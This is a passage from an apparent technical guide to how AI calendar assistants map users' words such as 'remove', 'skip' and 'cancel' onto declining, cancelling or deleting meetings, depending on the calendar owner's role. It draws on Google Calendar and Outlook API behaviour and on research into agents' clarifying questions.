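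Even with a complete attendee list, the assistant should leave out the calendar's owner and any rooms before counting to find out whether anyone else is involved. In Microsoft's dinner example, the organizer, Alex, is in the attendee list on a guest's copy but not on his own. In Google Calendar, an organizer who is also an attendee has a separate entry in the list, and a meeting room can have one too, marked `resource`. A list with one entry may therefore mean that Ana has invited one person or only booked a room.

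### Acting on somebody else's calendar

In Microsoft's example, Alex has made Adele his delegate, so she can change his calendar and answer invitations for him. A program signed in as Adele finds two calendars, hers and his. On Alex's calendar, `owner` is Alex, `canEdit` is true and `canShare` is false. Adele uses his calendar to invite Megan and Christie to a dinner. Alex is the organizer of the event, and `isOrganizer` is true on his copy. No field of the event names Adele, who appears only as the sender of the invitation message.

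As on a CalDAV server, the organizer role belongs to the calendar's owner. An assistant with delegate access to Ana's calendar therefore has the same power over the weekly review as Ana, whoever gives it instructions. If it works for Adele, it can still cancel the meeting, even though she isn't the organizer.

The risk is greatest when the delegate is also an attendee. Suppose Chloe manages Ana's calendar and tells her own assistant to remove Tuesday's review because she will be at the dentist. The assistant can access both Chloe's and Ana's copies of the event. Deleting Chloe's copy declines the meeting for her, but deleting Ana's cancels it for five people. The assistant should note whose calendar it is using and mention it when asking Chloe to confirm.

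Not everyone who can see a calendar can change its events. Google lets readers view events, but only writers and owners can change them. In Outlook, according to Microsoft's *Manage someone else's calendar in Outlook on the web*, an editor can create and change events, while a delegate can also respond to invitations for the owner. Microsoft allows delegates only on a person's primary calendar and only within the same organization. To check its access, the assistant has to rely on fields such as `owner` and `canEdit`, because Microsoft returns an empty list of permissions to anyone but the calendar's owner.

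Delegates may not see everything either. In July 2026 Google introduced a permission level that lets a delegate edit a calendar but shows its private events only as "busy" blocks and leaves them out of search results (Google, *New calendar sharing permission level and changes to recurring event visibility*, 2026). Google also began applying the strictest visibility setting in a recurring series to every date. If Ana had marked one of her twelve reviews as private, all twelve would become private and disappear from the delegate's searches. An assistant with this kind of access should say that it can't find the review, not that Ana has none.

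By default, Outlook sends replies to invitations only to the delegate, so Christie's reply about the dinner reaches Adele and not Alex. An assistant that searched Alex's mail would not find it, but could read Christie's answer in the attendee list on Alex's copy of the event.

#### When a delegate deletes an invitation in Outlook

A meeting request and a calendar entry are separate items in Outlook. According to Microsoft, the request arrives as a message in the mailbox, and Outlook automatically creates an event on the calendar. For delegates, deleting the message has not always left the calendar unchanged.

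In Outlook 2010, a delegate who deleted a meeting request meant for their manager could also remove the meeting from the manager's calendar. According to Microsoft, Outlook first displayed a warning. Clicking OK removed the meeting, while clicking Cancel kept both the request and the meeting. The delegate could also tick a box to turn off the warning, after which Outlook would remove such meetings without confirmation. Outlook logged the request as deleted "without responding", so the organizer probably received no notice.

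Microsoft changed this with an update dated 28 August 2012, after which deleting the request left a tentative entry on the manager's calendar. Outlook 2013 worked the same way. Microsoft's article covers only these two versions, so an assistant shouldn't rely on either behaviour in a current version. When tidying a manager's inbox, it should answer or keep meeting requests, and if it has deleted one, it should check the calendar.

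### Deciding the role

The following steps apply to one live entry on one calendar. They identify the event role of that calendar's owner, who may not be the person giving the instruction.

1. If the details are hidden, as with a "busy" block, or `privateCopy` is true, the result is **role unclear**.
2. If `eventType` shows an entry made from an email, an absence, focus time, a working location or a birthday, the result is **no other attendees**.
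3. If `organizer.self` or `isOrganizer` is true, look at the attendee list. If it is complete and contains nobody except the owner and any rooms, the result is **no other attendees**. Otherwise it is **organizer**.
4. If `organizer.self` or `isOrganizer` is false and the calendar's owner is in the attendee list, the result is **attendee**.
5. In any other case, the result is **role unclear**.

An incomplete list leads to "organizer" in step 3 because mistaking a shared meeting for a private entry is much worse than the reverse. The assistant may delete the meeting without asking and cancel it for everyone, whereas the reverse mistake only leads it to ask Ana one unnecessary question. When the role is unclear, the assistant should read the event again, from the organizer's calendar if it has access, or ask the user before changing anything.

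## From the user's words to a calendar operation

Once an assistant has found the event and knows the calendar owner's role, it must still work out what the user wants. People don't use calendar terms the way calendar systems do. Ben may say "cancel" when he only means he isn't coming, and Ana may say "I can't make it" when she wants to call off a meeting of five people. An assistant can seldom choose the right operation from the verb alone, but it usually can if it also considers the owner's role.

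### What a request refers to

Someone who wants a meeting gone can be referring to the entry on their calendar, to their own attendance, or to the meeting itself.

"Delete" and "remove" refer to the entry. A user who says "delete the review" wants it off the screen and probably wants the hour free, but hasn't said whether this should affect anyone else. "Get rid of" works the same way, though it often expresses irritation, which may be with the meeting rather than the entry. "Clear" normally applies to a period of time. If Ana says "clear my Tuesday morning", she means her private preparation hour, the weekly review and perhaps an invitation from somebody else, and each may need a different operation.

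"Skip" and "I can't make it" refer to attendance. When an attendee uses them, the meeting will presumably go on. That is less certain when an organizer uses them, because "let's skip this week" usually means that nobody will meet. "Drop" is more ambiguous. Ben can drop the review by leaving it, while Ana can drop it by no longer holding it, or drop Dev from it.

"Cancel" and "call off" refer to the meeting, but people also use "cancel" loosely to mean giving up only their own place, as a patient does in a dentist's schedule when cancelling an appointment. Ben probably means this when he "cancels" a meeting that Ana organizes. "Call off" has no such use, so an attendee who says it more likely wants the meeting stopped for everybody.

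Software makers sometimes match users' phrases to calendar operations. Little Bear Apps' *How to Manage Event Responses*, a guide to a tool that lets AI assistants manage Outlook calendars, pairs "Remove that old event from my calendar" with deleting and "Cancel tomorrow's team standup" with cancelling. The guide's heading makes clear that the second pairing works only if the user is the standup's organizer. An attendee could say the same words, but Microsoft's system would reject the cancellation.

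### How the role changes the meaning

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't determine the intended actions. By this definition, "Remove Tuesday's review" is fairly clear on Ben's calendar, where the assistant can only take him out of the meeting, but underspecified on Ana's, because she could want to free her own hour or everybody's.

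| What the user says | Role of the calendar's owner | Likely operation | Rival reading | Harm if the likely operation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove", "delete", "get rid of" | Organizer | Cancel for all, after asking | Free only her own hour | The others lose a meeting they needed |
| "Remove", "delete", "get rid of" | Attendee | Decline | Delete the copy without answering | The organizer gets an answer the user didn't want to send |
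| "Remove", "delete", "get rid of" | No other attendees | Delete | Move it to another time | The user loses their own note |
| "Clear" a day or morning | Mixed | A separate operation for each entry | Remove only private entries | The user drops out of meetings they meant to keep, or cancels them |
| "Skip" | Attendee | Decline one occurrence | Stay away without answering | The organizer gets an unwanted answer |
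| "Skip" | Organizer | Cancel one occurrence, after asking | Let the others meet without her | The others lose that week's meeting |
| "Drop" a meeting | Attendee | Decline, after asking which dates | Decline only one date | The user leaves a series they meant to stay in |
| "Drop" a meeting | Organizer | Cancel for all, after asking which dates | Hand the meeting to someone else | The group loses weeks of meetings |
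| "Drop" a person, "take Dev off" | Organizer | Remove one attendee | Change the person's task | The person loses their invitation |
| "Cancel", "call off" | Organizer | Cancel for all | Move it | People give the hour to something else |
| "Cancel" | Attendee | Decline | Ask the organizer to call it off | The organizer never hears the suggestion |
| "Call off" | Attendee | None yet; offer to write to the organizer | Decline | The organizer expects someone who isn't coming |
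| "I can't make it" | Attendee | Decline | Ask for another time | The organizer doesn't learn that the user wanted to come |
| "I can't make it" | Organizer | None yet; ask | Cancel, move, or let it run | The others turn up for a meeting she wanted to call off |

These are only starting points, and a stated reason can overturn any of them.

### Literal execution and the user's purpose

The simplest way to carry out a request is to run the command that matches the verb. The user can then predict what will happen, and the assistant doesn't act on guesses about the user's motives. On a calendar, though, taking a request literally can mean running the matching command or making only the change the user described, and the two can conflict. If Ana says "delete the review", the matching command would typically cancel the review for five people, but she described removing only one entry.

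The literal approach fails sooner with Ben. He isn't allowed to use the command that matches "cancel", so if he says that word, a strictly literal assistant could only refuse, even though he probably wanted something simple that he is allowed to do.

The companies that train the models want something in between. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, requires an assistant to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. But the assistant must not pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically requires. In OpenAI's example, if a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest how to approach the peer but may not message them on its own initiative.

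*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's corresponding document for its Claude models, says the models should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for better flow in their essay probably doesn't want new content.

Linguists have studied the same problem in conversation. They call an utterance that performs an action, such as requesting or refusing, a "speech act". *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example "Can you open the window?", which is literally about ability but can serve as a request. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, proposed that speakers sometimes intend the literal meaning seriously and sometimes only as a formality. Someone asked "Do you know the time?" may respond to both meanings ("Yes, I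 do, it's six") or only to the request ("It's six"). Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, concluded from later experiments that people ordinarily work out both meanings.

An assistant should do the same, because the purpose doesn't replace the literal meaning. When Ana says "I can't make it Tuesday", she is telling the assistant that she is unavailable, whatever she wants done about the review. The assistant can use that fact before it knows what she wants, for example by checking before it offers 11:00 on Tuesday as a new time.

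*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that language models understood indirect requests relatively poorly and attributed this to their strong reliance on literal meaning. The study covers only Korean, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so it is weak evidence about current assistants working in English.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier research in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. In another test it reviews, ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on.

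The assistant therefore has to infer the user's purpose, but within limits. A sensible rule is that it may rely on inference to choose a narrower effect on other people, but needs the user's words or an answer to a question before choosing a wider one. If Ana says "cancel the review", she is referring to the meeting, so the assistant can cancel it. If she says "remove the review", she is referring only to a calendar entry, so the assistant should ask before cancelling the meeting for the other four people. This fits OpenAI's preference for actions that disturb users and non-users as little as possible and are easy to reverse.

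With this limit, if Ana did want to cancel and doesn't see the question in time, four people will turn up for nothing. That is a smaller and more visible mistake than cancelling a meeting they needed, and the assistant can make it less likely by asking immediately.

### Context that settles a reading

Clark identified at least six sources of information that listeners use to understand an indirect request. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tests whether models can use information beyond the words of the request. Each model is given an indirect request and a picture of the situation, and has to infer from the picture what the speaker wants. For a calendar assistant, the event and the conversation provide similar context.

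The number of attendees can rule out one reading of a request. If Ana has a one-to-one with Chloe and can't come, the meeting can't happen without her, so she must want to cancel or move it. A meeting of five could go ahead without her, and a meeting of sixty very often should, especially if somebody else is chairing it.

A stated reason often shows whether the problem is with the user or with the meeting. If Ana says "Remove Tuesday's review, I'm at the dentist", the problem is her attendance. If she says "Remove Tuesday's review, the figures aren't ready", the problem is the meeting, and she is much more likely to want it cancelled or moved. The reason isn't conclusive, since Ana could be the only person able to present the figures, and then her dentist appointment might also mean cancelling or moving the review. The assistant therefore has good reason to ask what she wants when she mentions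 the dentist. When the figures aren't ready, it may be able to cancel without asking if Ana has cancelled reviews for that reason before.

The time left before the meeting affects both the choice of operation and its consequences. A week ahead, the assistant can wait for an answer and Ana can still find another time. Ten minutes ahead, people may already be on their way, so telling them matters more than tidying her calendar. After the meeting, "remove it" almost certainly refers to the calendar entry, because nobody can decline or call off a meeting that has already taken place, and a cancellation notice would confuse people.

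The user may also say whether to tell others. Little Bear Apps lets an attendee decline without notifying the organizer, and suggests this for an invitation from a mailing list. For a colleague's meeting, the assistant should normally send the response unless the user asks it not to. It should be more careful about sharing the reason. Ben may tell his assistant that he is seeing a doctor without wanting Ana to know, so the assistant should leave this out of the decline unless he asks to include it.

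An organizer's request to remove a meeting quietly conflicts with the attendees' need to know that it is cancelled. If Ana says "just quietly get rid of it", she may be thinking only of her own calendar, or she may not realize that four people would still expect a meeting. The assistant should tell her about those four people before it removes anything.

### Five requests

#### Ben says "cancel my 10 o'clock"

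Ben says this on Tuesday morning. He uses a time, "my 10 o'clock", to refer to a meeting. Clark, in *Making Sense of Nonce Sense*, described most mechanical parsers as choosing a sense for each part of an utterance and combining those senses. That method wouldn't connect a time of day to Ana's review, so the assistant has to check what Ben has on his calendar at 10:00. The assistant also can't infer from "my" that Ben is the organizer, because people say "my" about meetings they only attend.

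The calendar shows the weekly review, which Ana organizes and Ben attends. Ben can't cancel it for the others, so the assistant should decline that day's review for him. Google similarly instructs AI models to handle "cancel" with a tool for responding to invitations. The assistant doesn't need to ask first, because Ben can easily correct a mistaken decline by sending a new answer. But it should report the result precisely, for example, "I've declined today's 10:00 review for you. Ana and the others are still meeting."

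If he instead says, "Cancel my 10 o'clock, nobody has read the report," his reason concerns the whole group. The assistant should offer to suggest to Ana that she cancel the meeting, and shouldn't decline for him yet, since he may be willing to attend if she keeps it. If the 10 o'clock were a one-to-one with Chloe that Ben had organized himself, his original words would mean that he wanted to cancel it for both of them.

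#### Ana says "I can't make it Tuesday"

If Ben said this, it would be an ordinary refusal of an invitation. The encyclopedia article *Speech act* gives a similar example: someone answers an invitation to coffee with "I have class". Ana has no invitation to refuse, because the review is hers. She might want to cancel it, move it, or let the other four meet without her.

In *DoubleAgents* (2025), an assistant that helps organize seminars has instructions to consult the organizer about this kind of message. In one example, an invited speaker will be abroad for the week and asks for a later slot in May. The assistant has to ask whether to reschedule the speaker or give the slot to somebody else, because the speaker's absence doesn't determine what should happen to the seminar.

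The same is true of Ana's review, so her assistant should ask, "Should the other four meet without you on Tuesday, or would you rather cancel or move the review?" If she has already said that Chloe will run it, the assistant can let the review go ahead without asking. If she adds "let's do Wednesday", she wants to move it, so the assistant can look for a time on Wednesday.

If Ana wants the review to go ahead without her, the assistant should leave her entry in place, because deleting it could cancel the meeting. It can offer to tell the others that she won't be there. Until she answers, it should not change the meeting, since she can still choose any of the three options.

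#### Ben says "skip this week"

Ben is referring to his attendance on one date, and he expects the review to continue. If Tuesday's review hasn't happened yet, the likely operation is to decline that occurrence. He could also mean that he'll stay away without telling anyone, but he has accepted the series, so Ana will expect him unless she hears otherwise. Declining is the better default unless he asks the assistant not to notify anyone.

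The main danger is affecting too many dates. If this is the fifth of the twelve reviews and the assistant declines the whole series, Ben also drops out of the seven that follow. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which examines what AI agents have authority to do, makes a similar distinction for cancellations. One of its seven calendar outcomes is to cancel a single occurrence while preserving the others, the main series and the permissions. Declining isn't among the seven, but the same test works here. Afterwards, only Ben's answer for that one Tuesday should have changed.

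If Ana said "skip this week", she would more likely mean that the group shouldn't meet. Her assistant should still check, because she might expect the review to go ahead without her. It would be enough to ask, "Shall I cancel this Tuesday's review for all five of you?" If she said no, the assistant would leave the meeting in place.

#### Ana says "take Dev off the review"

"Take the review off my calendar" and "take Dev off the review" use the same verb, but the object is a meeting in the first and a person in the second. When Ana says the second, the assistant should remove Dev from the attendees and leave the meeting in place for Ben, Chloe and Eva.

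The assistant shouldn't remove Dev by cancelling the review and creating a new one. The other three invitees would get a cancellation and then a new invitation, and would have to respond again. According to Little Bear Apps, updating an existing event keeps people's responses, while deleting and recreating it doesn't.

Ana could also mean that Dev no longer has to prepare the review but should still attend. If she has just been assigning tasks, the assistant should ask, "Should I withdraw Dev's invitation, or is he still coming?" Otherwise her words are clear enough, but she may prefer to explain the change to Dev first, so the assistant should mention that he will probably get a message about it.

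If Dev were the only other attendee, removing him would leave Ana alone in the meeting, so she might want to cancel it instead. If she had invited him through a group address, removing that address could take other people off the list too. In both cases the assistant should tell her the consequence before acting. If Ben made the request, his assistant could only offer to pass it on to Ana, who decides whom to invite.

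#### A user says "remove it" of a cancelled meeting

Suppose Ana has cancelled the budget meeting and Ben's calendar still has an entry for it, marked as cancelled. When he says "remove it", he can only mean the entry, because the meeting is already cancelled and Ana no longer needs a reply to her invitation. The assistant should delete the entry from his calendar without sending a message, and it has no reason to ask for confirmation.

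If Ana says the same thing about a cancelled meeting that she organized, deleting it shouldn't notify anyone either. In Little Bear Apps' tool, the preview shows a cancellation going to attendees only if the user organized the meeting, it has attendees, and it isn't already cancelled.

The assistant does need to know that the meeting is off for everyone, and, as noted, a "cancelled" status doesn't prove that. The status may apply to only one date in a series that continues. Somebody may also have typed "Cancelled" into the title without cancelling the meeting. Before the assistant removes the entry from Ana's calendar, it is worth checking whether she told the others, because the entry may be the easiest place to find out whom she invited.

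### When to ask, and how

An assistant shouldn't ask for something it can look up. In an example from *A Study on Leveraging Search and Self-Feedback for Agent Reasoning* (2025), a user wants to cancel a meeting with Alicia, and the assistant asks for its date, start time and end time. A calendar search would have found a half-hour meeting at 10:00 with her name in the title.

Unnecessary questions also make necessary ones less effective. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. If Ben has to confirm every decline, he may have stopped reading the confirmation requests by the time the assistant asks him something important.

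Asking the user is worthwhile when the remaining interpretations would affect other people differently and the context doesn't settle which is right. Suppose Ana means "cancel" nine times out of ten when she says "remove the review". An assistant that always acts on the more likely interpretation will wrongly cancel a five-person meeting once in every ten requests. If it asks each time, Ana gives ten short answers to prevent one wrong cancellation, which seems worthwhile. The same odds wouldn't justify asking Ben about each decline, since he can easily reverse a wrong one.

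*AgentAbstain* pairs situations in which an agent should ask with similar ones in which it should act. Ana's Tuesday has such a pair. "Remove my 9 o'clock" refers to a preparation hour with nobody else on it, and the assistant can delete it. "Remove my 10 o'clock" has almost the same wording but refers to the review, so the assistant should ask.

#### Models ask about the target more than the damage

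In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents handle vague instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They kept the system and the correct action the same while varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tried the resulting 2,208 instructions on five combinations of model and coding tool.

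How precisely the instruction identified the target made the most difference. When agents acted on a precisely identified target, they took the right action and nothing more in 67.9% of runs, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake could spread and be irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the danger of the action had little effect on how many they asked. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can see the possible targets and ask which one the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't identify any missing fact.

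On a calendar, this could lead an assistant to check for the wrong information. If Ana has only one review on Tuesday, "Remove Tuesday's review" identifies the target, so an assistant that asks only about targets will proceed. But Ana hasn't said whether the other attendees should still meet. Once a developer has identified that missing fact, the assistant can ask her about it.

The study doesn't show how often calendar assistants make this mistake. Its agents did software maintenance tasks without having to confirm their actions, and the models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and a "mini" version of Codex, which are not the strongest now available. But it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a model to become cautious just because an action affects many people.

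Waiting for an error before asking the user to clarify won't help either. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a system that asks the user a follow-up question after a tool call fails for lack of information. But if an assistant wrongly deletes Ana's review, the call succeeds, so there is no error to prompt a question.

#### Wording the question

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone wasn't enough to make models ask well. The models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. The researchers therefore trained a model with a reward for useful questions. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward depends on the difference between the logarithms:

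```
gain = log P(correct answer, given the request and the reply)
     - log P(correct answer, given the request alone)
```

Suppose the fixed model initially gives cancelling Ana's review a probability of 0.5, and cancelling is what she wants. The assistant asks, "Should the other four still meet?" and she says no. If her answer raises the probability to 0.95, the gain is about 0.64 in natural logarithms. If the assistant instead asks, "Are you sure you want to remove it?" and she says yes, the probability may stay at 0.5, so the gain is zero, because Ana was always sure she wanted something removed. The calculation requires the correct answer, so researchers can use it in training but an assistant can't use it while helping Ana. It also ignores the harm a wrong choice would do, which the assistant must consider separately.

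"Do you want to delete or cancel it?" isn't much better, because Ana may not know the difference. A good question names the meeting and describes what will happen to the other people, so that either answer leads to a definite action. For example, the assistant could ask, "Should Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva still meet on Tuesday at 10:00?"

A request that covers several entries may need only one question. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long, incompletely described tasks, measures how much performance improves per question asked. By that standard, an assistant clearing Ana's Tuesday morning shouldn't ask her about every entry. It could say, "I'll delete your preparation hour and decline the supplier call. Should the others hold the 10:00 review without you?"

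An assistant may misunderstand a request that seems clear and not know it. *Presequences indirection applying speech act theory to ordinary conversation* examines exchanges in which a listener responds to one reading of a remark and then, two turns later, to another. One of its examples is "Do you know who's going to that meeting?", which can be a request for names or a lead-in to announcing them. In conversation, the listener's first response can reveal the misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct, but an assistant's first response may be a cancellation that has already gone to four people.

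A preview shows the user how the assistant has interpreted a request before it acts. Little Bear Apps' tool can show which meeting it would cancel, when the meeting is, and how many people would get an email, including how many are outside the user's organization, without changing anything. The date is worth including even when nobody has questioned it. In *ASPERA* (2025), a test of assistants on complex requests, a user asks to cancel all their meetings on "Wednesday next week", and the agent cancels those on Wednesday of the current week instead. If the agent had first shown the full date, such as "Wednesday 7 October" when the user meant the 14th, the user could have stopped it.

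## Declining, cancelling and deleting in Google Calendar

An assistant using the Google Calendar API has four ways to remove a meeting from a calendar or a person from a meeting. It can delete the event, set the event's status to "cancelled", change the user's response, or remove people from the guest list. Suppose Ana organizes a budget meeting on Thursday 15 October in Google Calendar. Ben and Chloe also use Google Calendar, while Dev and Eva use other systems.

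| Call | On Ana's calendar | On Ben's calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the event | Cancels the meeting for all five | Removes his copy and declines for him |
| Set `status` to `cancelled` | Probably the same as deleting | Undocumented; probably removes only his copy |
| Set the owner's `responseStatus` to `declined` | Ana declines and the meeting goes on | Ben declines and his copy stays |
| Take Dev out of `attendees` | Dev loses his invitation and the meeting goes on | Normally no effect on Ana's meeting |

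### The same delete request from Ana and from Ben

To delete the meeting, an assistant sends one line:

```
DELETE /calendars/primary/events/budget7f3a?sendUpdates=all
```

`primary` means the signed-in user's main calendar, and `budget7f3a` is the event's ID. According to Google's developer guide *Create events*, a new event appears on the attendees' main Google calendars with the same ID. Ana's assistant and Ben's can therefore send the same line, and whether it cancels the meeting depends only on which account they use.

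| Person | After Ana's request | After Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her entry disappears | Her entry stays and lists Ben as declined |
| Ben | His entry disappears and he gets an email | His entry disappears |
| Chloe | Her entry disappears and she gets an email | Her entry stays |
| Dev and Eva | They get an email, and their own systems update the entry | Their entries stay |

These results come from Google's help pages for users of the website or app. In its developer reference, Google describes the call only as deleting an event and doesn't distinguish organizers from attendees. It is reasonable to expect the API to behave the same way, since it works on the same calendars as the website, but a developer should test this with two accounts before relying on it.

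The deletion request has no body, so it can't include a reason for the decline or a confirmation that Ana means to cancel for everyone. A successful request returns an empty response, so the assistant can't tell from it what happened to the other four people. The Google Calendar deletion tool in LangChain, a toolkit for building programs on language models, returns "Event deleted" after any successful call. An assistant that relied on this message couldn't tell Ben whether the others were still meeting. It has to check his role before the deletion and word its report accordingly.

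If the connection drops and the assistant repeats the request, it may get error 410, which means the event is already gone. Google's *Handle API errors* advises developers to do nothing further in that case. The assistant shouldn't tell Ana the cancellation failed.

A Google user who lets an assistant decline meetings also lets it cancel them. Google lists four permissions that allow a program to delete an event, and each of them also allows it to change one. CalDAV, by contrast, has separate permissions for an organizer's messages and an attendee's replies.

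### What Ana learns when Ben deletes instead of declining

When Ben removes the event, Google notifies Ana that he has declined. Her guest list should therefore show the same answer as if he had opened the invitation and chosen "No". A guide by the software company 2sync gives the same result for both actions.

Google doesn't document whether Ana can tell that Ben deleted the meeting. She probably can't, because a guest's response has only four values and none of them means "deleted". Google's instructions also include no option like Outlook's "Don't Send".

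It is less clear what happens if Ben's assistant deletes the event with `sendUpdates=none`. Google defines `sendUpdates` as the choice of which guests receive notifications, so on a strict reading it doesn't apply to Ana, the organizer. Her copy is also in Google Calendar, which can record Ben's answer without an email. But if Dev had organized the meeting in Outlook, Ben's answer would normally have to reach him by email, and `none` might prevent that. An assistant that removes a meeting for an attendee should therefore use `all`, which at worst sends someone an unnecessary email.

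### Who gets an email

When an organizer deletes or changes an event, `sendUpdates` controls the notification emails. Google Calendar updates its own users' entries even without an email, but Dev's and Eva's entries need one to be updated.

| Value | Ben and Chloe | Dev and Eva |
|---|---|---|
| `all` | Lose the entry and get an email | Get an email that their systems can act on |
| `externalOnly` | Lose the entry without an email | Get an email that their systems can act on |
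| `none` | Lose the entry without an email | Get no email and probably keep the entry |

Until October 2018, developers had only the true-or-false setting `sendNotifications`. They could email everybody, including Google Calendar users whose entries would change anyway, or email nobody and risk outdated entries on other systems. Google (2018) announced that month that people on other systems would always get an email when an event was created, changed or deleted. It said that some calendar systems didn't update event details without one, and that many customers had asked for the change. Google added `externalOnly` to the API for the same purpose. In the release notes, Google describes `none` as a way to suppress all notifications, for example while an organization moves its calendars to another system.

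The website gives organizers a "Don't send" button, which according to Google applies only to guests who use Google Calendar. The button therefore corresponds to `externalOnly`. If Ana says "delete it, but don't email people", an assistant could easily choose `none`, because it looks like the literal translation. But `none` would also stop the emails to guests who don't use Google Calendar, so Dev and Eva might turn up on Thursday.

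Google states that when an organizer deletes an event, it keeps its own users' events up to date whether or not the organizer chooses "Don't send". A table in 2sync's guide claims that choosing "Don't send" leaves the event on the guests' calendars, but the same guide says a few lines earlier that Google removes the event from every calendar. The table's claim could be true of Dev's entry after an API call with `none`, but Google's account is the better evidence for what the button does.

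#### No documented default

Google documents no default for `sendUpdates`. The deprecated `sendNotifications` defaults to false, though Google warns that some emails might still be sent. A developer who sets neither parameter can't tell from the reference whether Google will notify Dev that the meeting is cancelled.

This is an easy mistake to make. Google's own sample code for deleting an event, in Java, Python, PHP and Ruby, sets neither parameter. LangChain's tool also leaves `sendUpdates` unset unless the model supplies a value. An assistant should always set it, and for a real cancellation `all` is the sensible choice. Ben's calendar updates without the email, but he may not notice the change and could spend Wednesday evening preparing for a cancelled meeting. `externalOnly` suits small corrections that Google Calendar users don't need to read about.

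Even `all` doesn't guarantee that every guest gets an email. According to Google, guests receive none if they have opted out of emails about calendar changes or if the event is in the past. Google gives this rule for new and changed events, and it probably covers deletions too. If so, Ana could delete last week's meeting without anyone getting an email, but it would stay on Dev's and Eva's calendars.

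### Setting the status to "cancelled"

An event's `status` is a field that programs can change, so an assistant can also try to cancel the meeting like this:

```
PATCH /calendars/primary/events/budget7f3a?sendUpdates=all
{ "status": "cancelled" }
```

Google defines the "cancelled" status as "cancelled (deleted)" and tells programs to remove their stored copies of events that have it, except for cancelled dates in a series, which need different handling. Setting this status should therefore have the same effect on Ana's calendar as deleting the meeting, although a developer might expect the meeting to stay on everyone's calendar with a line through it. Google doesn't specify what happens to the guests' copies.

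A successful `patch` request returns the event, so the assistant can check the new status in the response. After a deletion, it would have to fetch the event to check.

Google doesn't document what the call does on an attendee's calendar. Ben can't cancel Ana's meeting, and a copy he removes by hand also gets the status `cancelled`, so the call most likely removes only his copy. It is unclear whether Ana would then see him as declined. Ben's assistant doesn't need to know, because it can change his response or delete his copy instead, and both have documented effects.

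### Declining with a note

Ben tells his assistant, "I can't make the budget meeting, I'm travelling." The assistant changes his response and leaves everything else alone:

```
PATCH /calendars/primary/events/budget7f3a?sendUpdates=all
{
  "attendeesOmitted": true,              <- this is not the full guest list
  "attendees": [
    { "email": "ben@example.com",
      "responseStatus": "declined",      <- Ben's answer
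      "comment": "Travelling that day" } <- a note the others can read
  ]
}
```

Ana should see Ben as declined, and Chloe, Dev and Eva keep the meeting. Ben keeps his copy too, now marked as declined.

When a `patch` request contains a list, Google replaces the old list with the new one. Without the `attendeesOmitted` line, Google could therefore treat Ben's single entry as the whole guest list. Google says the line lets a program update only the participant's own response.

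Google also has an `update` call, which replaces the entire event instead of only the fields in the request. If Ben's assistant uses `update` to decline a meeting and leaves out a setting such as `guestsCanInviteOthers`, Google treats the omission as an attempt to reset that setting to its default. Only the organizer may change the setting, so the request can fail with the error `forbiddenForNonOrganizer`. Google recommends `patch` here. Elsewhere it recommends reading the event and then using `update`, because each `patch` request counts three times towards a program's usage limit, but this hardly matters for a single answer.

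Google's *Respond to event invitations* describes the note sent with a response as being for the organizer, but warns that all invitees can see it. The API's `comment` field is presumably the same note, so Chloe, Dev and Eva, as well as Ana, would see a private reason copied into it. If Ben wants only Ana to know, the assistant should leave the note empty and offer to write to her.

If Ben wants to attend at another time, he can propose one on the website, unless the meeting is an all-day event or has more than 200 guests. Ana can then review the proposal and save the new time. Google's event reference lists no field for a proposed time, so an assistant that has only the API could put "Free after 16:00" in the note. Ana would have to read it and move the meeting herself.

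#### Declined meetings that stay on the calendar

A user who asks an assistant to "remove" a meeting may be surprised to find it still on the calendar if the assistant only declined it. Google Calendar keeps declined events on the calendar but has a setting to hide them, according to *Declined events*, a help page from CalendarBridge, a service that copies events between calendars. CalendarBridge says it can't see whether a user has turned this setting on, so it puts "Declined:" in front of the title when it copies a declined event to another calendar.

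An assistant using the API probably can't see the setting either, so it shouldn't promise Ben that declining the meeting will remove it from his screen. It could say, "I've declined Thursday's budget meeting. It may still appear on your calendar as declined."

Deleting Ben's copy would clear the entry and decline the meeting, which is closer to the literal meaning of "remove". But deleting doesn't allow a note and is harder to reverse. Google shows deleted events in a calendar's trash only to people who had edit access to the calendar on which the event was created, so Ben couldn't find Ana's meeting there. After a decline, he can open the entry and change his answer. Declining is therefore the better choice if he says he can't come, but if he asks for the meeting to be taken off his calendar, the assistant can delete his copy, since Ana will still learn that he isn't coming.

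When every guest has declined, Google Calendar marks the event and offers the organizer a way to cancel it, a feature introduced in June 2018 (Google, 2018). Ana's assistant could also check whether every guest has declined and, if so, ask her whether she still needs the hour.

### Letting the meeting go on without Ana

Ana says, "I can't make Thursday, but the others should go ahead." Instead of deleting her entry, her assistant can decline for her.

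If Ana is also an attendee, she has her own response in the guest list. The assistant reads the event, changes that response and sends back the complete list:

```
PATCH /calendars/primary/events/budget7f3a?sendUpdates=all
{
  "attendees": [
    { "email": "ana@example.com",   "responseStatus": "declined" },  <- the only change
    { "email": "ben@example.com",   "responseStatus": "accepted" },
    { "email": "chloe@example.com", "responseStatus": "accepted" },
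    { "email": "dev@example.com",   "responseStatus": "accepted" },
    { "email": "eva@example.com",   "responseStatus": "needsAction" }
  ]
}
```

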